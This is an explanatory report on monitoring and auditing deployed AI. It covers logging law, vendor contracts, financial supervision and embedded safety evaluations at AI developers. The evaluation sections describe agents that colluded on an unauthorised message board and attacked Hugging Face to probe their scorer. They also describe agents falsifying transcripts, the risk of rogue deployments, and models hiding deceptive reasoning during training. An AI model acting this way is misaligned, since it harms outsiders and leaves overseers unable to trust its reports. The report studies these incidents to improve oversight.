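The shop can count the bank's cancellations only if it can tell which visitors are the bank's agents. Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which one. They compare these to watermarks, the hidden marks some developers put in AI-generated text or images, but identifiers would also cover an agent's use of tools and websites. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support standards for identifiers that also indicate which developer is accountable.

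In the coat example, the bank's name would be more useful than the developer's. The developer may have no record of the conversation, and thousands of other products may use its model. An identifier for the shop would ideally name the deployer and the session, so that the shop could tell the stranger whom to contact and the bank could find the conversation.

An agent could give a false identity if the identifier were only a line of text. The card networks' schemes address this with signed requests, but a signature proves only that the sender holds a certain key. Somebody still has to check which company the key belongs to and cancel it if it is stolen. An agent whose owner wants to stay anonymous can send unsigned requests, and the shop then has to decide whether to serve it.

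### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make logging compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which probably do not include the bank's assistant. A system can be high-risk if it is a product regulated under the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as assessing people for loans or jobs. Helping customers to cancel orders is not on that list. If the bank used the same model to assess loan applicants, the logging rules would apply.

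Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, or to monitoring the system in use. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). For those systems, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act lists no fields for a loan system, and aai-institute's *record keeping*, a guide to putting the rules into practice, also finds no specific guidance in the Act on what data to record. A log without prompts or replies might therefore be enough, unless the Commission asks for more in its guidelines on these articles.

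The Act places duties on a system's "provider", meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, sets out the main logging duties:

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record relevant events |
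| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give a competent authority access after a reasoned request |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs for at least six months |

The log retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires banks and other financial institutions to keep the logs with the documentation they must keep under financial law.

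The duties on providers and deployers to keep or hand over logs cover only logs "under their control". A bank that built a loan system on another company's model and used it under its own name would probably be both provider and deployer. It would have to keep its own logs, but these articles would not require the host to keep the copies on its servers or the model's developer to keep anything. The bank would need a written agreement with its suppliers for any information and technical access it needed from them.

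Only authorities can ask for logs under Article 21. They have to give reasons and keep what they receive confidential. For a bank's loan system, the authority would normally be the bank's financial supervisor. The article gives no access to a rejected applicant, a university researcher or another bank with the same problem. It also doesn't create a regular feed of logs, so an authority needs a reason to look before it sees one.

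None of these logging duties applies yet. The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. For those products, the Commission can limit some requirements, including those in Articles 12, 19 and 21, where other EU product law offers at least equal protection.

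The rules will largely exempt systems already in use. If a lender starts using a loan system on 1 December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to the system until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. It is unclear whether replacing the model inside a loan system with a newer version would count as a significant change. If it does, many systems will lose the exemption quickly, because developers retire old models.

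### What companies can already export

Much of the technology for a logging hook already exists, but AI companies built it for their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic each offer large business customers a compliance interface that lets the customer's software retrieve employees' conversations. A customer might use this to search for leaked secrets or answer a court's request. OpenAI also has an audit log for organisations that build on its API, but this covers administrative events such as logins and new access keys, not conversations such as those between a bank's AI assistant and the bank's customers.

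Microsoft's audit log for Copilot includes who used the assistant, when, and which files it consulted. It leaves out the text of prompts and replies, which Microsoft stores separately for authorised searches. Google's cloud service records administrative changes automatically, but customers generally have to switch on the logs that show who accessed data. They can also choose to save a model's requests and replies. Amazon Bedrock, the service in the coat example, can write every request and reply to the customer's own storage, but only if the customer turns this on. A bank could use Bedrock for a year without anyone turning it on, and find this out only when the stranger complained.

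These logs differ in format as well as content. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports on its own operation, has been developing common field names for generative AI. They include the agent's identifier, the tool it used and the number of tokens. Separate fields record the model requested and the model that replied, which could help a bank notice a substitution if the host reports it honestly. Prompts and replies are optional because they may contain sensitive information. A regulator that wanted comparable logs from forty banks could start with these conventions, but it would have to make some of the optional fields compulsory.

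In all of these arrangements, the customer controls the log. An administrator at the bank decides what to record, how long to keep it and who may see it. The bank's supervisor or auditor can use these interfaces only if the bank chooses to give them access or the law compels it to.

### Where a hook would find nothing

Some customers buy a model under a zero-retention contract, in which the developer or host agrees not to store prompts and replies after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, because a supplier cannot leak conversations it has not kept. But the contract also leaves investigators without a supplier's copy to compare with the customer's own log. When a US court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve output data for a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, the order did not affect API customers with zero-retention agreements.

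A zero-retention contract limits only what the supplier keeps. The bank can still keep a full log, and a law could require it to. The supplier could help verify that log without storing any conversations. It could count the requests and keep a hash of each exchange combined with a random number that only the bank stores. An auditor could then check the bank's log against the supplier's hashes. Existing contracts may not allow this, so the parties would have to agree to it or a regulator would have to require it.

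A hook on the developer's own servers would miss every conversation held through a cloud company. For the bank in the example, the hook would have to be on AWS's servers. If the bank bought access from a reseller that bought it from a cloud company, the cloud company's log would show the reseller's account, and only the reseller could connect a request to the bank. If the reseller were one of the anonymous ones that Zhang and colleagues found, an investigator might be unable to trace the request to the bank.

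Open-weight models that run on the operator's own computers are even harder to cover. There may be no host, no gateway and no bill for tokens, and the operator can remove a logging hook from software it controls. A bank that used such a model to assess loan applicants would still have to keep logs under European law, because the duty depends on how the bank uses the system and not on where the model runs, but a fraudster would ignore that duty. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies supplying computing power could help oversee large deployments of this kind. Such a company might notice that a customer was running thousands of agents, but it would not necessarily see what they were doing, and it would not see a model on somebody's own machine at all. The only independent record might then be the server log of a shop the agent had visited.

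## What monitoring can a customer secure by contract?

A bank that wants to see more than its own log can ask its suppliers to promise access, and it has the most leverage before it signs. Customers usually ask for an audit right, which is a contractual or legal right to inspect another party's systems, records or premises. Evaluators who work inside a developer negotiate their own agreements. An ordinary business customer gets its audit right mainly from the data processing addendum, the part of a supplier's contract that covers how the supplier handles personal data.

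### What three developers grant

The table compares the audit clauses in three standard contracts, each titled *Data Processing Addendum*, from OpenAI (2025), Anthropic (2025) and the French developer Mistral AI (2026). A large customer may negotiate better terms.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer may inspect | What it needs to confirm that OpenAI handles its personal data as agreed | The relevant controls and compliance with the addendum | Compliance with the addendum, with findings limited to what concerns that customer |
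| Who inspects | The customer or someone acting for it | The customer or an auditor it names | An independent auditor whom both sides choose |
| Notice | A reasonable written request | Both sides agree a start date | At least 90 days |
| How often | Once a year | Once in 12 months, or sooner if there are signs of non-compliance or a data regulator requires it | Once a year |
| Who pays | The customer | The customer, with some exceptions for Anthropic's own costs | The customer |
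| Role of documents | A summary of audit reports can replace an inspection where the law permits | Anthropic supplies audit reports and certificates on request | The customer must try documents first |
| Use of the findings | Confidential to OpenAI | Only to meet audit duties or check compliance | Confidential to Mistral AI |

OpenAI grants customers a right to audit only to the extent that data protection law requires it, so a customer in a country without such a law may have no audit right. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum*, which covers a separate product, allows an audit only if the customer has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

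Many customers will settle for a certificate or an auditor's report. Anthropic offers a SOC 2 report, for which an outside auditor examines a company's controls, such as those for security and confidentiality. A small bank probably could not do that work better itself. But the bank does not choose what the auditor examines, and a SOC 2 report would not normally include how often a model gets an order number wrong.

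### An audit of the wrong order

Suppose the bank had bought its model directly from one of these developers and asked for an audit on 3 November, the day of the wrong cancellation. Its auditor could check who at the developer was able to read the customer's conversation and whether the developer deleted it on time. She would probably find nothing wrong, even though the model had swapped two digits, because the developer had handled the data as it promised.

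She might also arrive too late. With 90 days' notice, she could not visit Mistral AI before 1 February. A supplier that kept conversations for 30 days would have deleted this one two months earlier.

To investigate the mistake, the bank would need the developer to promise to give advance notice of changes to the model, identify the exact version that answered each request, disclose known error rates, and provide help from its engineers after an incident. None of the three data addenda contains these promises. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit its purpose, and offer no warranty that the outputs are accurate.

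The audit clauses also set no penalty for a bad result, so the bank would have to rely on the rest of its contract. Under Anthropic's terms, it could leave at any time by giving notice, or allege a material breach and give Anthropic 30 days to fix it. To seek compensation, it would first have to try informal talks. After 45 days, either side could go to arbitration, which takes place in Dublin for European customers. Except where one side has agreed to cover claims by outsiders, damages exclude lost profits and cannot exceed the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A bank that had paid €40,000 in that period could recover at most that amount, which might not cover the audit and the lawyers.

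A contract can also restrict the customer's own tests. The nightly run of 200 cancellation requests should be allowed, but Anthropic forbids customers to reverse engineer its services or to help anyone else do so. A bank that hired a university group to work out how the model works internally could break that rule, and attempts to provoke harmful answers could break the usage policy. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes has broken either, which would switch off the assistant the bank was trying to check.

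Some contracts give the developer the right to audit the customer. When customers run Mistral AI's models on their own computers, Mistral may inspect their premises and systems to check that they are complying with the agreement. If it finds a breach, the customer pays for the audit. Mistral has reason to want this right, since it has handed over a copy of its model and could not otherwise see what happens to it.

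### The laws behind the clauses

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires some supplier contracts to give the customer audit rights. The regulation distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the coat example, the bank is a controller. Article 28 requires it to have a binding contract with each processor, and the audit clause comes from Article 28(3)(h). The processor must give the controller all the information needed to show that the processor is meeting its obligations under the article. It must also allow and contribute to audits, including inspections, by the controller or an auditor the controller appoints.

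Article 28 of the GDPR does not specify the notice, frequency or price of audits, which lets developers set different terms. It does mention inspections, so a European bank could object if OpenAI offered it only a summary. But the bank could not use the article to demand an inspection of the model's general accuracy, because the audit concerns the processor's handling of personal data.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives banks, insurers and other financial firms broader rights against their technology suppliers. Under Article 28 of DORA, a bank remains fully responsible for the work it hands to suppliers. It must keep a register of its technology contracts and decide in advance, according to risk, what it will audit and how often. Article 29 requires it to consider, before signing, whether it will depend too heavily on one supplier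 and whether a long chain of subcontractors would make an important service hard to monitor.

Article 30 requires every contract to include terms on where the supplier will process data, its help with technology incidents, its cooperation with the bank's supervisors and the bank's right to terminate. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the contract must also give the bank, its appointed auditor and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. All three may copy documents on site if the documents are critical to the supplier's operations. If an audit would affect other customers' rights, the bank and the supplier can agree on another way to provide the same assurance.

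DORA also requires an exit plan for these important services, and the supplier must keep providing them for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. If the bank is replacing an AI model, it would also have to repeat its tests, because the new model might make fewer mistakes with order numbers but more with refunds.

Under DORA, whether a function is critical depends on how badly its failure would damage the bank's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law. An assistant that cancels coat orders probably doesn't support a critical function, so the bank would get the basic clauses but no guarantee of unrestricted access. It would have a much better claim to that access if it used the same model to make payments or assess loans.

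Suppliers of important services to European banks must give unrestricted access, so they need terms that go beyond one audit a year on a scope the developer has to accept. DeepL, a translation company that develops its own AI, offers some in its *DORA Addendum*. Microsoft's *Financial Services DORA Addendum* (2024) lets customers and regulators take copies of essential documents on site. If an audit could disrupt other customers or affect their rights, Microsoft promises to make commercially reasonable efforts to find an alternative that gives a similar level of assurance.

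### When supervisors inspect the supplier

Bank supervisors increasingly ask about AI that banks do not run themselves. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that American regulators want to know what limits banks put on AI agents and how they would shut them down. Eurozone banks must also map where they use AI, including through suppliers, so that they can switch systems off and restart them safely. How well a bank can answer such questions depends on what its suppliers tell it.

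DORA lets supervisors oversee some suppliers directly. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities identify the most important suppliers partly from the contract registers that financial firms keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They designated 19 companies in November 2025. A lead overseer for each company can demand information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations. A supplier that refuses information or an inspection risks a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The recommendations do not bind the supplier, but as a last resort national authorities can make banks suspend or end their use of its service.

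None of the 19 companies is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Officials indicated at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that such developers would probably qualify in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but the officials gave no timetable. Suppliers can volunteer, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The same article reports about 30 supervisors, which is few for 19 companies of this size.

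Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on the list for reasons other than training models, but all three belong to groups that develop AI, and Google sells its Gemini models through its cloud. An overseer inspecting Google Cloud could therefore probably ask about Gemini as a service to banks. In the coat example, the overseer could inspect AWS, the bank's host. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that overseers might examine a supplier's own suppliers more closely by assessing how it handles subcontracting. That could give them an indirect view of a developer whose models AWS runs.

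Britain has a similar scheme, which also includes no specialist AI developer. Its Treasury designated four cloud providers as critical third parties in July 2026 and five more firms, including Bloomberg and BlackRock, in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Oversight covers only the services the financial system depends on. A parliamentary committee had recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

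American regulators have had a comparable power for much longer and need no designation to use it. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank pays another company for certain services, including clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar functions, its regulator can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. An AI that handles customers' accounts might well fit that description, but a developer that only supplied a general-purpose model could argue that it performed no banking service. Regulators already examine significant suppliers, as Covington's *OCC RFI on community bank engagement with core and essential service providers* (2025) notes. Their examination reports are confidential, so the public cannot easily tell whether they have ever examined an AI developer.

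Unlike bank regulators, the regulator of credit unions has no power to examine their technology suppliers. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has asked Congress since 2015 to consider granting it. If a credit union and a bank bought the same AI assistant, only the bank's regulator could examine the supplier.

### Where the contract runs out

A contract can let a customer monitor its own traffic. A bank can negotiate for a full record of its AI assistant's conversations, and this is becoming easier to get. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), Anthropic began offering business customers a service in September 2026 that keeps Claude's activity data in the customer's own cloud storage. But no bank can expect the right to read another bank's conversations, so if the same model made the same mistake at forty banks, each would see only its own case.

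The contract also binds only the companies that signed it, so the shop and the stranger whose order disappeared cannot use the bank's audit right. Card networks reduce this problem by making every member accept common rules, but no such rules cover the bank, the shop and the model's developer together.

Each extra company between the customer and the developer makes the right harder to use. Under BRYTER's *Addendum Claude* (2026), for example, the customer's agreement is with BRYTER, a German software company whose product uses Anthropic's Claude. If the customer suspected a fault at Anthropic, it would normally have to ask BRYTER to raise it. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* make the partner the customer's only point of contact for requests about Mistral's products on the partner's infrastructure.

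Under the GDPR, a processor must impose the same data protection obligations on any further processor it hires, and it remains liable to the controller if that company fails to meet them. In the coat example, however, AWS runs the model without passing the conversation to the developer. This protects privacy, but it also means the developer is probably not a processor of the bank's data, so the GDPR gives the bank no right to audit the company best able to explain the error.

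Large customers can get terms that small ones cannot. Anthropic has modified its terms for US government customers who buy through the reseller Carahsoft. Ordinary customers get the standard terms, which Anthropic can change 30 days after posting an update. Small American banks that rely on suppliers for AI want regulatory standards to deal with the added risk, according to *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026).

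Banks' experience with older technology suggests that audit rights and government examinations do not guarantee openness. American regulators said in September 2026 that the companies that run banks' basic account and payment software sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their checks on suppliers (Campbell, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, 2026). Banks and financial technology firms had already asked for closer supervision of these companies, which they called a "bottleneck" for anyone trying to switch supplier (Bloomberg Government, *Banks Urge OCC to Increase Scrutiny of Core Service Providers*, 2026). A bank that would need a year or more to replace a supplier cannot easily threaten to leave over an unsatisfactory audit.

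### Five thousand audits or one

Suppliers can reasonably object to letting every customer inspect them. Suppose 5,000 financial firms each sent auditors to a developer for two days a year. With 250 working days, the developer would have an average of 40 audits in progress every day, most of them covering the same controls. Its security staff would spend their time answering questionnaires. Each auditor could also see other customers' data or learn how to attack the system, so thousands of inspections might make everyone's data less safe.

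A single certificate avoids that, but the supplier usually hires the auditor and agrees on what the auditor will examine. A pooled audit gives customers more control because several of them appoint one team, agree on what it should check, and share the cost and findings. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773, which fills in details of DORA, allows pooled audits, certificates and suppliers' own audit reports. For critical or important functions, it forbids firms from relying only on certificates and suppliers' reports over time. Customers already pool audits of cloud services. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, an association of European banks and insurers, has audited Google Cloud for its members.

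Banks could also audit an AI developer as a pool, but they would probably need to change the standard contracts first. Mistral AI limits an audit's findings to information relevant to the individual customer. Anthropic limits what the customer may do with the results, and OpenAI treats them as its own confidential information. Each developer would have to agree to let the banks share their findings with one another.

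The pool would also have to look at more than data handling. If the member banks shared their records of wrong cancellations, one team could compare them, see that the same model had made the same mistake at more than one bank, and ask the developer to explain it.

Covington reports that the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has asked whether it should share parts of its examinations of suppliers with more of those banks. If it did, a small bank could learn what examiners had found without paying for an audit or negotiating the right to one.

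## What do outside evaluators see when an AI company lets them in?

Even a pooled audit would look mainly at how a developer handles its customers' data. In 2026, a few research organisations could examine more because some developers let them work inside the company. In these embedded assessments, independent evaluators have access to the developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. Nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants already admit inspectors in this way (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

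So far these evaluators have mostly studied developers' internal use of AI. Developers use large numbers of agents to write code, run experiments and help train their next models. These agents never deal with the public, but they can still harm outsiders, as they did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

### From test accounts to desks

Before 2026, outside evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model through an API, shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts its testers signed. The testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and they had to keep the contract terms and their results from unreleased models confidential. Until OpenAI published those excerpts, readers of a published test had little way of knowing what the tester had agreed to leave out.

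In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found weaknesses nobody had known about. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems.

METR was also running a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their hidden reasoning. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether the companies' agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue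 deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months.

Each company decided which of its own secrets METR could disclose. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, but none of them could veto the report, a clear improvement on contracts that required approval. However, METR had also let companies leave the exercise silently at any point before they approved the use of their information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out.

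METR says that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected how hard it argued against redactions (the removal of material before publication). It also says that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices are understandable, but they mean that readers can't take a lack of criticism of a particular company as a good sign.

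### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The attack left traces on Hugging Face's systems, including new accounts, requests for private datasets, malicious uploads and commands running on its servers. Investigators can use such traces to work out what an intruder did, but seldom why. Only OpenAI had the agents' hidden reasoning, the transcripts of their actions and the messages they sent one another.

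OpenAI let in two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They set out the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked on site for a total of six days, took no payment from OpenAI and had seven specific questions to answer, mostly about events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them run far more AI analysis than a customer normally could. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report.

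The evaluators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to trick the test's automatic scorer into passing them. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

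Hugging Face could hardly have worked out from its server logs that the agents wanted to understand how they were being graded, rather than just get the answers. The difference matters for preventing another attack. A company could protect itself from agents that only want the answers by keeping answers off its servers, but agents that want to understand their grading might break into any system where they expect to find a clue.

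The transcripts were not fully reliable, because agents had tried to falsify some of them. About 7% of those the team examined contained at least one instance of an agent making it look as if it had run a different command. The falsification the team saw was all small in scale, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive the scorer, not human investigators. A hash chain would not have exposed it, because hash chains only detect changes made after a record is written, and these records were false from the start.

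Six days was also very little time, because the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If all three investigators had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each one and no time for the transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. The investigators also could not question the main model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Although they could read an agent's reasoning, they could not rerun the situation with one detail changed to see if the agent would act differently.

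The agreed scope excluded several matters, including earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI published a separate report, which the three had not seen beforehand and did not check. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their own report in response to OpenAI's comments. Their account of the agents' behaviour is much better evidence than OpenAI's word alone would have been, but it does not establish whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

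METR later called for fuller investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to the training runs that encouraged it, find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and judge whether the developer's remedies address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts first.

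### What a finished model can hide

An ordinary test before release would not have prevented the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a powerful model internally long before selling it. The danger also depends on things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the company monitors all its agents and how it responds when a monitor raises an alarm.

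Evaluators with access to training can also compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages. Charnock and colleagues cite an analysis of OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. At the start, the possibility of being under evaluation came up in the model's reasoning about 2% of the time. The figure later passed 20%. An outsider who tested only the last checkpoint could measure the final rate, but not see the rise or find out which part of the training caused it.

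Signs of trouble can also disappear during training. A model may start to reason openly about deceiving its developer, then later stop writing such thoughts down or learn to phrase them innocently. It would look safer at the end of training than in the middle, though it might still behave the same way.

A developer's own tests can miss such problems too. Anthropic studied a model that had learned to pursue rewards at the expense of its instructions. The company's automatic tests did not detect severe misalignment, meaning a serious gap between the model's aims and those its developer intended. Yet the model was very willing to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An outsider who reads only a company's published scores would have no reason to suspect that the tests were at fault.

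### Four agreements at OpenAI

In September 2026, after details of the attack became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised such evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

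OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, had worked with OpenAI before. The other two are Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
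| Task | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Use models' internal activity to monitor and debug training |
| Duration | Four months, with six people | Two assessments planned | Six weeks from early December | Continuing collaboration |
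| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their hidden reasoning, selected tests, and many old transcripts | The models' internal activity |
| Payment and staff approval | Unclear | Usually takes no payment; staff approval unclear | No payment; OpenAI approves each evaluator | Unclear |
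| Redaction and publication | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; strict limits on using what staff say | OpenAI may remove confidential information | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information; no published results from internal-only models | OpenAI may remove confidential information; findings are mainly for its own researchers |
| Escalation | A board committee can read the full report | A board committee can read the full report | OpenAI's executives, then the board committee, or the committee directly | A board committee can read the full report |

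The committee is the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. Evaluators who handle sensitive material have to work in OpenAI's offices on its devices, according to *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually make an evaluator wait before moving to a competitor.

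Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that one of OpenAI's monitors did not work for a week. Under Apollo's rule on conversations, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also makes remarks like the engineer's, which are the most likely to alert an evaluator to a problem, the hardest kind of evidence to use.

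Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a different limit. Its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may publish results only about released models. The public could therefore learn that OpenAI's tests work well on released models without learning that they fail on a more capable internal one. The committee will receive the complete findings, so somebody outside the company's management should know about any such failure. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what it received and how any refusal affected its conclusions.

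These rights to describe the limits of the work are the biggest change since 2025, when OpenAI's contracts made their own terms confidential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes OpenAI's agreement to them as essential to the pilot. Readers still don't see the missing evidence, but the rights make it harder for a company to present a narrow assessment as thorough.

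### Is this what OpenAI promised?

Many AI safety researchers thought the agreements fell far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

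Von Arx objects that colleagues help an investigator find out what she has missed. An evaluator who can request any document still has to know that it exists. An employee with ordinary access might come across it in a discussion between engineers, or hear about it from a worried colleague. Transluce has every reason to speak well of its own pilot, but it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

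OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and can ask OpenAI for formal statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Starting cautiously is reasonable when outsiders could see how a company trains its best models. Such caution would explain the small first phase, but it doesn't explain as well why Altman promised something larger two months earlier.

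OpenAI says the agreements meet commitments it made under the White House accord of 29 September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge. He still welcomes the pilots because they were voluntary and OpenAI picked credible partners.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and accused Meinke of trying to influence decisions while talks continued, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

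Apollo had planned to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developer's control, that demanding tests did not provoke them to do so, that they had not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Access to part of one model's training could provide evidence on the first claim for that part only, and little evidence about internal use. Chen described the access as "initial", so more may follow, but there are only four months, and spending the first on negotiation leaves less time for the rest of the work.

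Apollo had already said the terms fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Faisal reports that OpenAI opposes publicly run oversight because it believes the US government lacks the necessary expertise, and that OpenAI argues companies can stay safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo. That argument becomes much weaker if those evaluators say they cannot see enough.

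Anthropic pledged an ongoing arrangement, according to Charnock and colleagues, whereas METR's March exercise lasted three weeks and took place six months before the pledge. In November, METR also published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR cites the report as an example of what outside evaluators had already achieved, not as part of the promised programme. The report shows that Anthropic still gives METR unusual information, but it is weak evidence that anyone outside the company has yet had the same access as an employee.

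### What would a better agreement contain?

Charnock and colleagues wrote before the November agreements but covered most of the points that later caused trouble. They divided the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions.

| Question | Main options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of agents, limits on what agents can do, model alignment | At least these three |
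| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When does an assessment happen? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after an event, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or big changes |
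| What terms apply? | Rights of access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

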